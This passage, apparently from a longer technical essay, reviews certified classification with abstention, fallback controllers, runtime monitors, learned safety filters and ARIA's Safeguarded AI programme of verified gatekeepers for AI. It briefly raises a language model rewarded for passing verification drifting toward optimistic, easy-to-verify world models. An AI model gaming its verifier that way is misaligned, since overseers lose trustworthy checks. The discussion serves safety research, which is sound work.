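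*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only when the class probabilities are known exactly, which they never are in practice. But deciding whether to classify doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with $d = 0.2$, it is enough to know that the probability exceeds 0.8. A range from 0.85 to 0.95 is therefore sufficient, but a range from 0.7 to 0.9 is not, because the probability could be below 0.8.

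*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. One is ambiguity, for example where classes overlap, which more training data may not remove. The other is novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or an attacker has altered the image. Chow's rule is a poor defence against attackers if the probabilities come from the network itself. Networks can be highly confident about adversarial examples, as *Position* notes, and the rule does not abstain when confidence is high.

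### Abstaining without a certificate

A certificate gives the classifier a reason to answer that does not depend on its confidence. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built this into the network as an extra output, $\bot$, which means "no answer". Let $y_j$ be the score of the winning class $j$, and let $K_i$ be the Lipschitz constant of class $i$'s score. The score of the extra output is

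$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\,\bigl\{\,y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\epsilon\,\bigr\}.$$

The abstention score $y_\bot$ is the strongest rival's score plus the most that the rival could gain on the winner inside the ball. Suppose "panda" scores 5, "gibbon" scores 3, and each score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the gap between them can shrink by at most 2 per unit. At radius 0.5, $y_\bot$ is 4, so the network answers "panda", and no image in the ball can score higher for "gibbon" than for "panda". At radius 1.2, $y_\bot$ is 5.4, which is higher than 5, so the network abstains.

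Leino and colleagues prove that whenever such a network gives a label, the original network is locally robust at that input. If it abstains wherever it lacks a certificate at radius $\epsilon/2$, no two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other can get different labels, though it may abstain on one or both. A network that always abstains also meets this condition, so training never treats the abstain output, $\bot$, as the correct label, and it penalizes the network for abstaining on any training image.

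Certified accuracy is just as strict, because it gives no credit for a correct label without a certificate. Abstaining therefore counts as much as an error, so $d = 1$. De Palma's certified network at radius 8/255 labels 55% of unaltered images correctly but has certificates for only 35%, so this scoring treats 20 correct labels in every 100 images as errors. If having a person check an image were a fifth as bad as an error, those 20 abstentions would count as only 4 errors.

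Part of the accuracy loss in the published figures comes from counting abstentions as errors. Without this penalty, a network that never answers would get a perfect score. But the penalty also means that 35% certified accuracy does not imply a 65% chance of a wrong label.

### How much robustness abstention buys

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that allowing a classifier to detect altered images instead of labelling them correctly increases the achievable radius of robustness by at most a factor of two, if computing time doesn't matter. He calls a classifier that may abstain a detector. A detector is robust on an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every altered version in the ball, either gives the correct label or abstains.

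The earlier example with a cat at 0.50 and a panda at 0.65 shows where the factor comes from. At radius 0.1, the two balls overlap, but a detector can still be robust on both images by abstaining in the overlap. This works at any radius below 0.15, the distance between the two images, because at 0.15 the cat's ball reaches the unaltered panda. An ordinary classifier can be robust on both images only at radii below 0.075.

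Tramèr's proof turns any detector that is robust at radius $\epsilon$ into a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$:

1. Run the detector on the image, which an attacker may have moved by up to $\epsilon/2$. If the detector gives a label, use it.
2. If it abstains, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of this one for any that the detector does label, and use that label.

The search must succeed, because the unaltered original lies within $\epsilon/2$ and the detector labels it. Any image the search finds lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, so its label is correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

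The search would take far too long for a real network, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computation, so a claim of very robust detection should surprise researchers as much as a claim of very robust classification. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 had claims that implied classifiers far better than any known. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at an $\ell_2$ radius of 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at radius 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks that were not designed to evade detection.

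The robustness claims for certified networks are proven, and they closely match the factor of two. One detector was certified on 37% of images at radius 8/255, and one classifier on 39% at 4/255. Tramèr cautions that the theorem is less informative in this case, because unlimited computation could certify more images.

The conversion also works in the other direction, and an efficient certifier makes it practical. A network that answers only when it has a certificate at $\epsilon/2$ is a detector for attacks up to $\epsilon$. If both the original and the altered image have certificates, the midpoint between them lies in both certified balls, so their labels agree. The best network of Melis and colleagues, with certificates for 65% of images at 2/255, would give a detector with 65% robust accuracy at 4/255. But the detector also abstains on unaltered images without certificates, so its clean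 accuracy falls from 79% to 65%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on $d$.

### Refusal is also an action

In Chow's rule, the penalty $d$ for declining to classify is fixed and known in advance. A robot has no such number for standing still, which is one of the actions in its world model and has its own uncertainty set. The verifier has to bound the risk of standing still from the same records and assumptions it uses to bound the risk of moving.

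Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring an AI system while it runs and disabling it if the world model looks wrong. They add that disabling the controller of a moving car would be unsafe, so they require a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state.

Suppose a self-driving car is on a motorway in fog, with a limit of 1% on the probability of a crash. The verifier can consider two actions:

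| Action | Best estimate of the risk | Worst case over the uncertainty set |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.2% | 2% |
| Stop in the lane | 1% | 5% |

A verifier that rejects every action over the limit will not let the car continue. If the car stops whenever an action is rejected, it takes an action with five times the estimated risk of continuing and two and a half times the worst case. This happens even though the verifier's calculation is correct, because it never applied the limit to stopping.

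A fixed limit of 1% amounts to Chow's rule with $d = 0.01$. It assumes that refusing carries a known risk of 1%, but here the risk of stopping could be 5%. A better rule evaluates every available action, including the fallback, and if none meets the limit, takes the one with the lowest worst-case risk. Under this rule the car continues, and it should also report that it is operating outside its limit.

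This rule doesn't settle every case. If stopping had an estimated risk of 1.4% and a worst case of 1.5%, an engineer who compared worst cases would choose stopping, but one who compared estimates would choose continuing. The worst cases for the two actions can also come from different worlds. Continuing may be most dangerous if the road ahead is blocked, and stopping if a lorry is close behind. The engineer could instead compare the two actions within each plausible world and choose the one that is never much worse than the other, but this requires a judgement about how much worse is acceptable.

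Ideally, the car would never get into this position. Before it entered the fog, it might have been able to leave the motorway at a worst-case risk below 1%. A verifier that checks only whether the next stretch is safe can approve every step towards a position where no action is safe.

### Keeping a way back

The *simplex architecture* is an established way of avoiding this. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. A baseline controller does the job less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it starts from a certain set of states, called the recoverable set. A decision module watches the system and switches to the baseline controller before the advanced one can take the system out of that set. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains why checking the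 next state for safety is not enough. Physical systems have inertia, so a robot that is still a metre from a wall can already be unable to stop before hitting it.

Proving the baseline controller safe in advance is difficult, and for nonlinear systems no direct method exists. Mehmood and colleagues therefore replace that proof with checks while the system runs. In their black-box version, nobody needs to verify either controller. The decision module always holds a stored backup plan, and at each step:

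1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a sequence that starts with this command and then takes the system somewhere safe.
3. The decision module checks the whole sequence, by simulation if the system is deterministic or by reachability analysis if it is not.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
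5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest.

In an invented example, the warehouse robot travels at 1 metre per second towards a junction that it must not enter, and it needs at most 1 metre to stop. Its backup plan is always to drive forward for one more second and then brake, which takes up to 2 metres. The plan passes at 3.5 metres from the junction and again at 2.5 metres, but fails at 1.5 metres. The robot then carries out the rest of the previous plan, which is to brake, and stops at least half a metre short of the junction.

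The proof of safety is that the system starts with a safe plan and only ever replaces it with another safe plan, so it always has one, whatever the two controllers propose. Mehmood and colleagues tested the system on simulated F-16 aircraft with neural networks as controllers. When 15 aircraft crossed a circle at once, the networks alone caused a collision. With the decision module, the aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart and ended up circling as if on a roundabout.

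A decision module that rejects every new plan would also count as correct, but the system would be safe and useless. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the advanced controller keeps full control. Each of its commands must leave a safe plan available, the baseline controller must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan. Real controllers will meet these conditions only approximately, so some unnecessary refusals will remain. After each refusal, however, the system follows a plan that the module has already checked, which is much better than stopping in the lane.

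### How far the short window helps

Nora Ammann uses this architecture to answer the worry that guarantees may be feasible only over short periods, when errors have little time to grow. The verifier only has to prove, over perhaps two time steps, that the baseline controller could still recover the system, not that the advanced controller will be safe all day. If two more steps under the advanced controller would take the system out of the recoverable set, the baseline controller takes over after one. Ammann adds that this makes the specification easier to write, because "the baseline controller can recover from here" is a simpler property than safety in general.

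Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar proposal for whole deployments. The developer approves a system for a limited time, and the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode at the end unless the verifier has approved a further period. Shorter periods are easier to verify but leave less time for the next verification. Suppose a robot's certificate covers 60 seconds, verification takes 20 and a safe stop takes 5. The robot must begin to stop at second 55 unless it has a new certificate, so the verifier must start work by second 35. If certificates covered only 20 seconds, the verifier could never finish before the robot had to begin stopping.

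The weak point of Ammann's argument is that it still depends on a long horizon, now for the fallback. Two steps are enough only because the recoverable set consists of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues make this a requirement: each stored plan must be *permanently safe*, meaning that the system stays within its limits if it follows the plan to the end and then repeats the last command for ever. This is plausible for a parked robot. For fixed-wing aircraft, they suggest flying in non-intersecting circles until people can intervene, but this is permanently safe only if the model ignores that aircraft run out of fuel.

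The recoverable set also depends on a trusted world model. Mehmood and colleagues assume the model is accurate, which they do not consider overly burdensome because traditional control theory makes the same assumption. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet and the robot needs 1.8 metres to stop. Every check gives the same result as before, so the robot brakes 1.5 metres from the junction and slides 0.3 metres into it. If the uncertainty set had included stopping distances up to 1.8 metres, the plan would have failed the check at 2.5 metres, and the robot would have braked there and stopped in time. On a dry floor, the wider set would reduce performance somewhat by making the robot stop a metre earlier than necessary.

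A runtime monitor may not help here. If it detects that the robot is taking longer to slow down than the model predicts, the sensible response is to switch to the fallback. But the fallback is a braking plan that relies on the same model, so the error that triggers the switch also makes the fallback unreliable.

Dalrymple and colleagues deal with this in their example of a self-driving car. The backup system gets a world model with weaker assumptions, which allow more possible worlds, so the set is more likely to contain the real one. Proving anything over a larger set is harder, so the specification has to require less. The backup might only have to bring the car to the roadside without a collision, rather than reach the destination. They also allow for several levels of backup.

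Ammann's argument is convincing for systems with a simple, well-tested fallback, because testing the brakes in a closed aisle is much easier than gathering evidence about everything a planner might propose. The argument is weak for an epidemic. A government that relaxes its measures for two weeks might hope to reimpose them if cases rise, but whether this would still prevent serious harm depends on the unknown growth rate.

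### When refusal is cheap

A text assistant that refuses to draft a letter leaves the user where they were before they asked. Ammann describes an extreme version in which each task has a provably unique solution, and the system may only give that solution or decline. It can therefore convey at most one bit of information per task, which leaves it little room to manipulate anyone. The scheme works because declining does no harm. But if a parent asks an assistant what to do about a child who has swallowed a battery, a refusal may delay treatment.

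A classifier's refusals also stop being harmless once it is part of a larger system. Mangal and colleagues point out that people rarely use a classifier by itself. If a car's vision network abstains on a road sign, the planner must still choose a speed, and the harm from abstaining depends on what the planner does without the sign. In many other systems, a person takes over. Hendrickx and colleagues count saved time among the benefits of abstention, as long as people have to step in for only a small number of cases. But Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can exploit failed certification checks to make a model less useful. If a security desk can check 100 photographs a day by hand and an attacker alters 300 so that they lose their certificates, the staff will either fall behind or stop looking carefully.

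Other actions can wait. If the verifier rejects the robot's route before the robot has left its dock, the main consequence is a late delivery. Two of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose also allow delay. A laboratory can hold back an order for synthetic DNA while somebody examines it. If a verifier rejects an AI system's translation of an old program into a safer programming language, the company can keep running the original, although any security holes that the translation would have closed remain.

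The cost of refusal therefore depends less on whether the system classifies or acts than on what happens afterwards. It is low when:

- the present situation stays safe if nobody does anything, as with a robot in its dock but not a car in a motorway lane;
- the action will still be available later, and waiting for it does little damage;
- any fallback has evidence of its own, and does not rely on the assumptions that led to the refusal;
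- the people or systems that take over can cope with the number of refusals;
- nobody can gain by provoking refusals.

Sorting holiday photographs meets all five conditions, and most benchmarks for certified classifiers assume a similar setting, even though they count abstentions as errors. A robot in a busy aisle fails the first condition if forklifts also use the aisle. Refusal therefore makes certified action harder than certified classification for systems already in motion, because the verifier must certify the fallback as well as the proposed action.

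Designers can often make refusals less harmful. They can keep the robot in its dock until it has a certificate for the whole route, or mark out bays along the aisles where it can safely wait. These measures take floor space and time, but the decision is then no longer urgent. Nobody can make waiting safe in an epidemic, because at a growth rate of 11% a day, cases double during a week spent waiting for a certificate.

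## What certified action under learned models has cost in experiments

The warehouse robot is an invented example, so its figures can't show how much certification reduces performance in practice. Measuring that would require running the same planner with and without a verifier, then reporting how many of the planner's actions the verifier overrides and how much worse the robot does its job as a result. The clearest published numbers instead compare the success rate that a method can certify with the rate that its controller achieves in simulation.

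### Bounds computed from samples

Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, present a tool that controls a system without knowing its equations. It produces a policy and a lower bound on the probability that the policy succeeds. It needs a simulator to sample from and a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, and it works as follows:

1. It divides the state space into cells. Each cell becomes one state of an *interval MDP*, a robust MDP in which every transition probability can lie anywhere within an interval.
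2. For each cell and action, it runs the simulator many times from the centre of the cell and records where the system lands.
3. The real system might start elsewhere in the cell. The tool therefore draws a box around each landing point, big enough to hold the landing points for all the other starts under the same random disturbance. The Lipschitz constant determines the size of the box.
4. A box that lies wholly inside a target cell counts towards the lower end of that transition's interval, and a box that only touches the cell counts towards the upper end. A standard confidence bound turns the counts into probabilities.
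5. The tool then solves the robust Bellman equation, with the worst permitted probabilities at every step.

The bound is sound if all the intervals hold at once, which they do with 99.9% confidence. The set is rectangular because the adversary can choose new probabilities on every visit to a cell.

Badings and colleagues tested the tool on ten systems with one to four state variables. For a temperature-control task with two variables, it certified a 76.8% chance of staying safe with 1,000 samples per state-action pair, 97.3% with 10,000 and 99.7% with 100,000. The policy certified at 76.8% still succeeded in all 1,000 simulations.

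A short calculation reproduces that 76.8% and suggests where the missing 23 points went:

1. The model has about 21,300 transitions. The tool splits its 0.1% chance of error evenly among their intervals and between the two ends of each, so each upper limit may be wrong with a probability of about 0.000000023.
2. Suppose that none of the 1,000 samples leaves the group of cells where the tool expects the system to land. The largest probability $p$ of leaving that the samples allow satisfies $(1-p)^{1000} = 0.000000023$, so $p$ is about 1.7%.
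3. The tool counts leaving as a failure, and the worst case assumes a 1.7% chance of it at every step. Over 15 steps, the horizon in the tool's sample code for a safety task, the chance of success is $(1-0.0174)^{15}$, or 76.8%.

The lost certainty thus seems to come almost entirely from an event that never happened in the samples but remained possible. The bound rises so quickly because ten times as many samples lower $p$ to 0.18%.

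Longer tasks need more data. In the "mountain car" benchmark, a car needs many steps to reach the top of a hill. Its certified chance of success was 5.5%, 77.0% and 97.4% at the three sample sizes. The same formula gives 7%, 77% and 97% for a trip of 105 steps, a length chosen here to fit the middle figure. This is the $(1-e)^n$ from the discussion of horizons, with $e$ taken from real data.

The 77.0% bound took about 7.5 billion samples because the model has 250,500 cells and three actions. The resulting policy then succeeded in all 1,000 simulations, which took about 105 steps each, or about 100,000 in total. Those simulations alone show, at the same 99.9% confidence, that the policy succeeds at least 99.3% of the time. They cover only one policy from one starting point, though. The interval MDP gives a bound for every starting cell and lets the tool search for the policy, but here it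 needed tens of thousands of times as much data.

Wide intervals can also make the policy worse. On a pendulum task with Gaussian noise and 1,000 samples per pair, the certified probability was zero and the policy succeeded in only 10.8% of simulations. The tool probably had little basis for choosing between actions because they all looked hopeless in the worst case.

A tighter set fixed this without more samples. An ordinary interval MDP limits the probability of each target cell separately. If nine neighbouring cells each have an upper limit of 2%, the adversary can assign the group a total of 18%, even when the samples show that the whole group gets at most 2%. The tool's "two-layer" version also limits the total for each group of cells. With the same 1,000 samples per pair, the pendulum policy then succeeded in 99.7% of simulations, although its certified probability of success was still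 zero to three decimal places. In a one-variable temperature task with 100,000 samples, the two-layer version raised the certified probability from zero to 73.8%. In most other tasks, it added a few percentage points at most.

Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, developed the method behind the tool and tested it on a simulated car in a maze. The state was the car's position, and they used 200 million samples. Their guarantee bounds, with 95% confidence and no time limit, the probability that the car reaches the goal without first hitting an obstacle. On a 12-by-12 grid with one steering input per cell and action, the bounds were vacuous. Dividing each cell into four or nine smaller squares, each with its own input, shrank the boxes enough to give informative bounds. The car and data were unchanged,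 so the coarse grid had caused the vacuous result.

Finer grids and more variables soon require too much computation. Badings and colleagues used 12 cells per variable in their temperature tasks, which gave 144 cells for two variables and 20,736 for four. At the same resolution, ten variables would give about 62 billion.

Neither paper compares its policy with one from a method without guarantees. There are also no overridden actions to count, because the policy comes from the certified model and there is no separate planner to override. A policy that succeeds in all 1,000 simulations can't have lost much reliability to certification, though it may take a slower path than an uncertified policy would.

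### Filters that estimate uncertainty

A *safety filter* switches from a planner to a fallback, like the decision module in a simplex architecture. But the filters here rely on neural networks that nobody has proved correct.

They can handle much richer inputs than a grid of cells. A *latent world model* is a neural network that compresses camera images into a shorter list of numbers and predicts how each action will change that list. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses one to build a filter that stops a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. The training data were 1,300 recorded runs: 1,000 used random actions, 150 lifted the bag cleanly and 150 spilled the sweets. The same filter then safeguarded the actions of a human operator and two learned policies. No one could collect 150 collisions with warehouse workers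 to train a filter in the same way, because the collisions could injure people.

The filter gives each situation a value, which is negative if the model predicts failure even with the best possible actions. The value is therefore only as accurate as the model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which never appears in the training data. When the model simulates the car driving into that region, the next image it predicts shows the car somewhere safe. A filter that relies on this image will allow the action.

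Their remedy is to train $K$ networks to predict the next state and to treat disagreement among them as a danger in its own right. If $f_k$ is the distribution that network $k$ predicts and $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is, the disagreement is

$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k).$$

The first term is the total spread, and the second is the part due to the randomness that each network predicts. If every network predicts the same wide distribution, $u$ is zero, which is right if the outcome really is random. But $u$ is also zero if every network makes the same mistake.

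The filter treats a transition as unfamiliar when $u$ exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that, for example, at least 95% of familiar transitions stay below it. This guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses. Calibration can't determine that share because the recorded data contain only familiar transitions. Seo and colleagues report that the filter effectively prevented failures in simulation and on a real robot arm, including when a person used the arm to play Jenga by remote control. These results are useful evidence that the robot is safer with the filter, which the guarantee doesn't establish.

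Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, let the filter adjust its switching rule in response to its observed errors. For each proposed action, the filter computes a range of possible safety values and switches to the fallback if the range suggests danger. In the long run, the share of wrong ranges stays below a level that the user sets. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, which is apt because at a level of 5%, about 50 ranges in 1,000 can be wrong, and all 50 might occur at the blind junction. In tests on a simulated car and a standard set of safety environments, the filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold. Because that baseline is also a filter, the comparison doesn't show what is lost by filtering.

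*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) comes closer to a certificate. It uses conformal prediction to decide when to switch from the planner to a learned fallback, which has no safety proof. It then runs the planner, switching rule and fallback repeatedly as a single policy, and uses the recorded trajectories to bound the chance that the next one will enter a forbidden state. This bound holds however bad the networks are but, like the 1,000 simulations of the mountain car, it covers only the policy that produced the trajectories, under the same conditions. A new planner or a rearranged warehouse would require new runs.

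### Which results can be compared

| Study | Task and state | Set or estimate | Guarantee and duration | When it overrides a planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | Temperature control, 2 variables | Intervals from 10,000 samples per pair | Sound bound at 99.9% confidence, fixed horizon | No separate planner | 97.3% certified, 100% in simulation |
| | Mountain car, 2 variables | Same | Same confidence, until the goal | No separate planner | 77.0% certified, 100% in simulation |
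| | Pendulum with Gaussian noise, 2 variables | Same | Same confidence, until the goal | No separate planner | 0% certified, 96.7% in simulation |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Car in a maze, 2 variables | Intervals from 200 million samples | Sound bound at 95% confidence, until the goal | No separate planner | Vacuous on the coarsest grid only |
| Huriot and colleagues | Simulated car and safety environments | Range of safety values, adjusted after errors | Limit on the rate of wrong ranges, in the long run | When the range suggests danger | Fewer violations than with a fixed threshold |
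| Seo and colleagues | Jenga and other tasks, camera images | Disagreement among networks | Limit on false alarms for familiar transitions | When the value is too low | Prevented failures, by the authors' account |
| *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* | Bag of sweets, camera images | One learned model | No sound bound for the real arm | When the value is too low | Tested with one operator and two policies |

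*The results for Badings and colleagues are for ordinary interval MDPs.*

Only the first four rows have sound bounds, and even their percentages are hard to compare. Most of the difference between the 97.3% for temperature control and the 77.0% for the mountain car comes from the length of the task, since the calculations above put the unexplained risk per step at about 0.18% and 0.25% respectively. Neither figure is comparable to the 35% certified accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, because that is a share of images, while these are bounds on the probability of completing a single task.

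An override rate for one of the filters would not measure how much certification restricts a system either, because a filter can interfere rarely and still miss dangers that a sound verifier would have to account for. The Gaussian-process experiments of Berkenkamp and colleagues fall between the two groups, because their practical algorithm lacked the full guarantee of their theory. Reachability analysis of a neural controller with known dynamics shows how loose the verifier's bounds are, but it does not test certification under a learned model.

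Given enough samples, the sound bounds on most tasks rose above 97%, and the policies still worked in simulation. In this respect, the results are more encouraging than those for classifiers. However, the conditions were very favourable. The simulator could be restarted in any cell as often as needed, its rules never changed, and a valid Lipschitz constant was already known.

### From small tasks to open-ended ones

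The tasks with sound bounds have at most four variables, and the tasks with camera images have no sound bound on what the real robot will do. The intended applications of GS AI, such as electrical grids and supply chains, involve many variables and need a sound bound. They also include people who respond to what the AI does.

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that better prediction alone will not close this gap. A model trained on driving records may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions. But a safety engineer needs to know how the risk would change if visibility got worse while everything else stayed the same, which is a causal question. Badings and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the state and the action themselves in a simulator. Records from a working robot may not separate causes this way, for example if its operators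 always slowed down in fog.

Delgrange proposes a more ambitious approach in his 2026 research agenda, which appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiments. A *foundation world model* would be a lasting model that an agent reuses from task to task. It would consist of parts that the agent can recombine, and each part would carry a measure of its own reliability. When a delivery robot finds a corridor blocked, for example, the system would go through a loop:

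1. A large language model proposes a formal specification for the new situation, or splits the task into smaller ones.
2. It writes a program in a modelling language that existing verifiers can read. This program serves as the world model.
3. A verifier checks the program against the specification and reports any counterexamples.
4. The language model revises the program, and the system derives a policy from it.
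5. The robot carries out part of the task, records what happens and starts again.

Delgrange also wants to generate the robot's rewards from the specification, so that learning and verification have the same goal. He notes that this is intractable for general temporal logic, the usual language for requirements such as "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions", but that some restricted logics can be learned efficiently.

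The loop could produce candidate models quickly, though he acknowledges they may be inconsistent. Coverage is a harder problem, because even a consistent program may be wrong about whether forklifts use the real corridor. He hopes for new policies after a few interactions, but Badings and colleagues needed thousands of samples for each state-action pair to get useful bounds, so the language model's prior knowledge would have to make up for the missing data.

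He also suggests rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification. This could push it towards optimistic models, since a program in which nobody ever enters the corridor is easy to verify but makes the real corridor no safer. The definition of GS AI also requires specifications to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, so someone other than the language model would have to approve each new one.

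### How ARIA's programme has changed

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, was to provide the largest public test of GS AI. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. ARIA (2024) described three technical areas, covering mathematical tools, machine learning and applications, and opened a first call for £3.5 million. For the machine-learning area, ARIA (2025) planned to award one organisation a grant of £18 million.

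ARIA never awarded that grant. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time and is the first author of the GS AI paper, explains why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had already concluded that he would more likely than not reject every applicant.

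ARIA then cancelled a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. It again cites the pace of AI progress, which it says disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Existing projects will continue as scheduled. One of the project teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

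Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he has become a technical adviser. Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). The first is the speed of frontier progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million into mathematical tools. The second is that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Neither the thesis nor ARIA's earlier explanations name the difficulty of uncertain world models as a reason.

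ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now puts cybersecurity first. It is giving £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help to prove properties of production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A further call invites teams to build security-critical components in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system. In an earlier American defence programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

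Physical systems remain a later goal in the thesis, including controllers with a runtime monitor and a backup. The mathematical work is also meant to handle uncertainty with and without probabilities, which a world model made of sets of distributions would need. For epidemics, the climate and the economy, the programme aims for scientific models that people can audit, and it may check them for consistency instead of correctness. Ammann says certified autonomy is not the goal in these fields.

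The security projects could show how far AI reduces the effort of writing proofs. They will provide less evidence about the effort of estimating a world model, because the call asks for proofs under stated threat models and assumptions, and a team chooses its threat model much as a robustness researcher chooses a radius.
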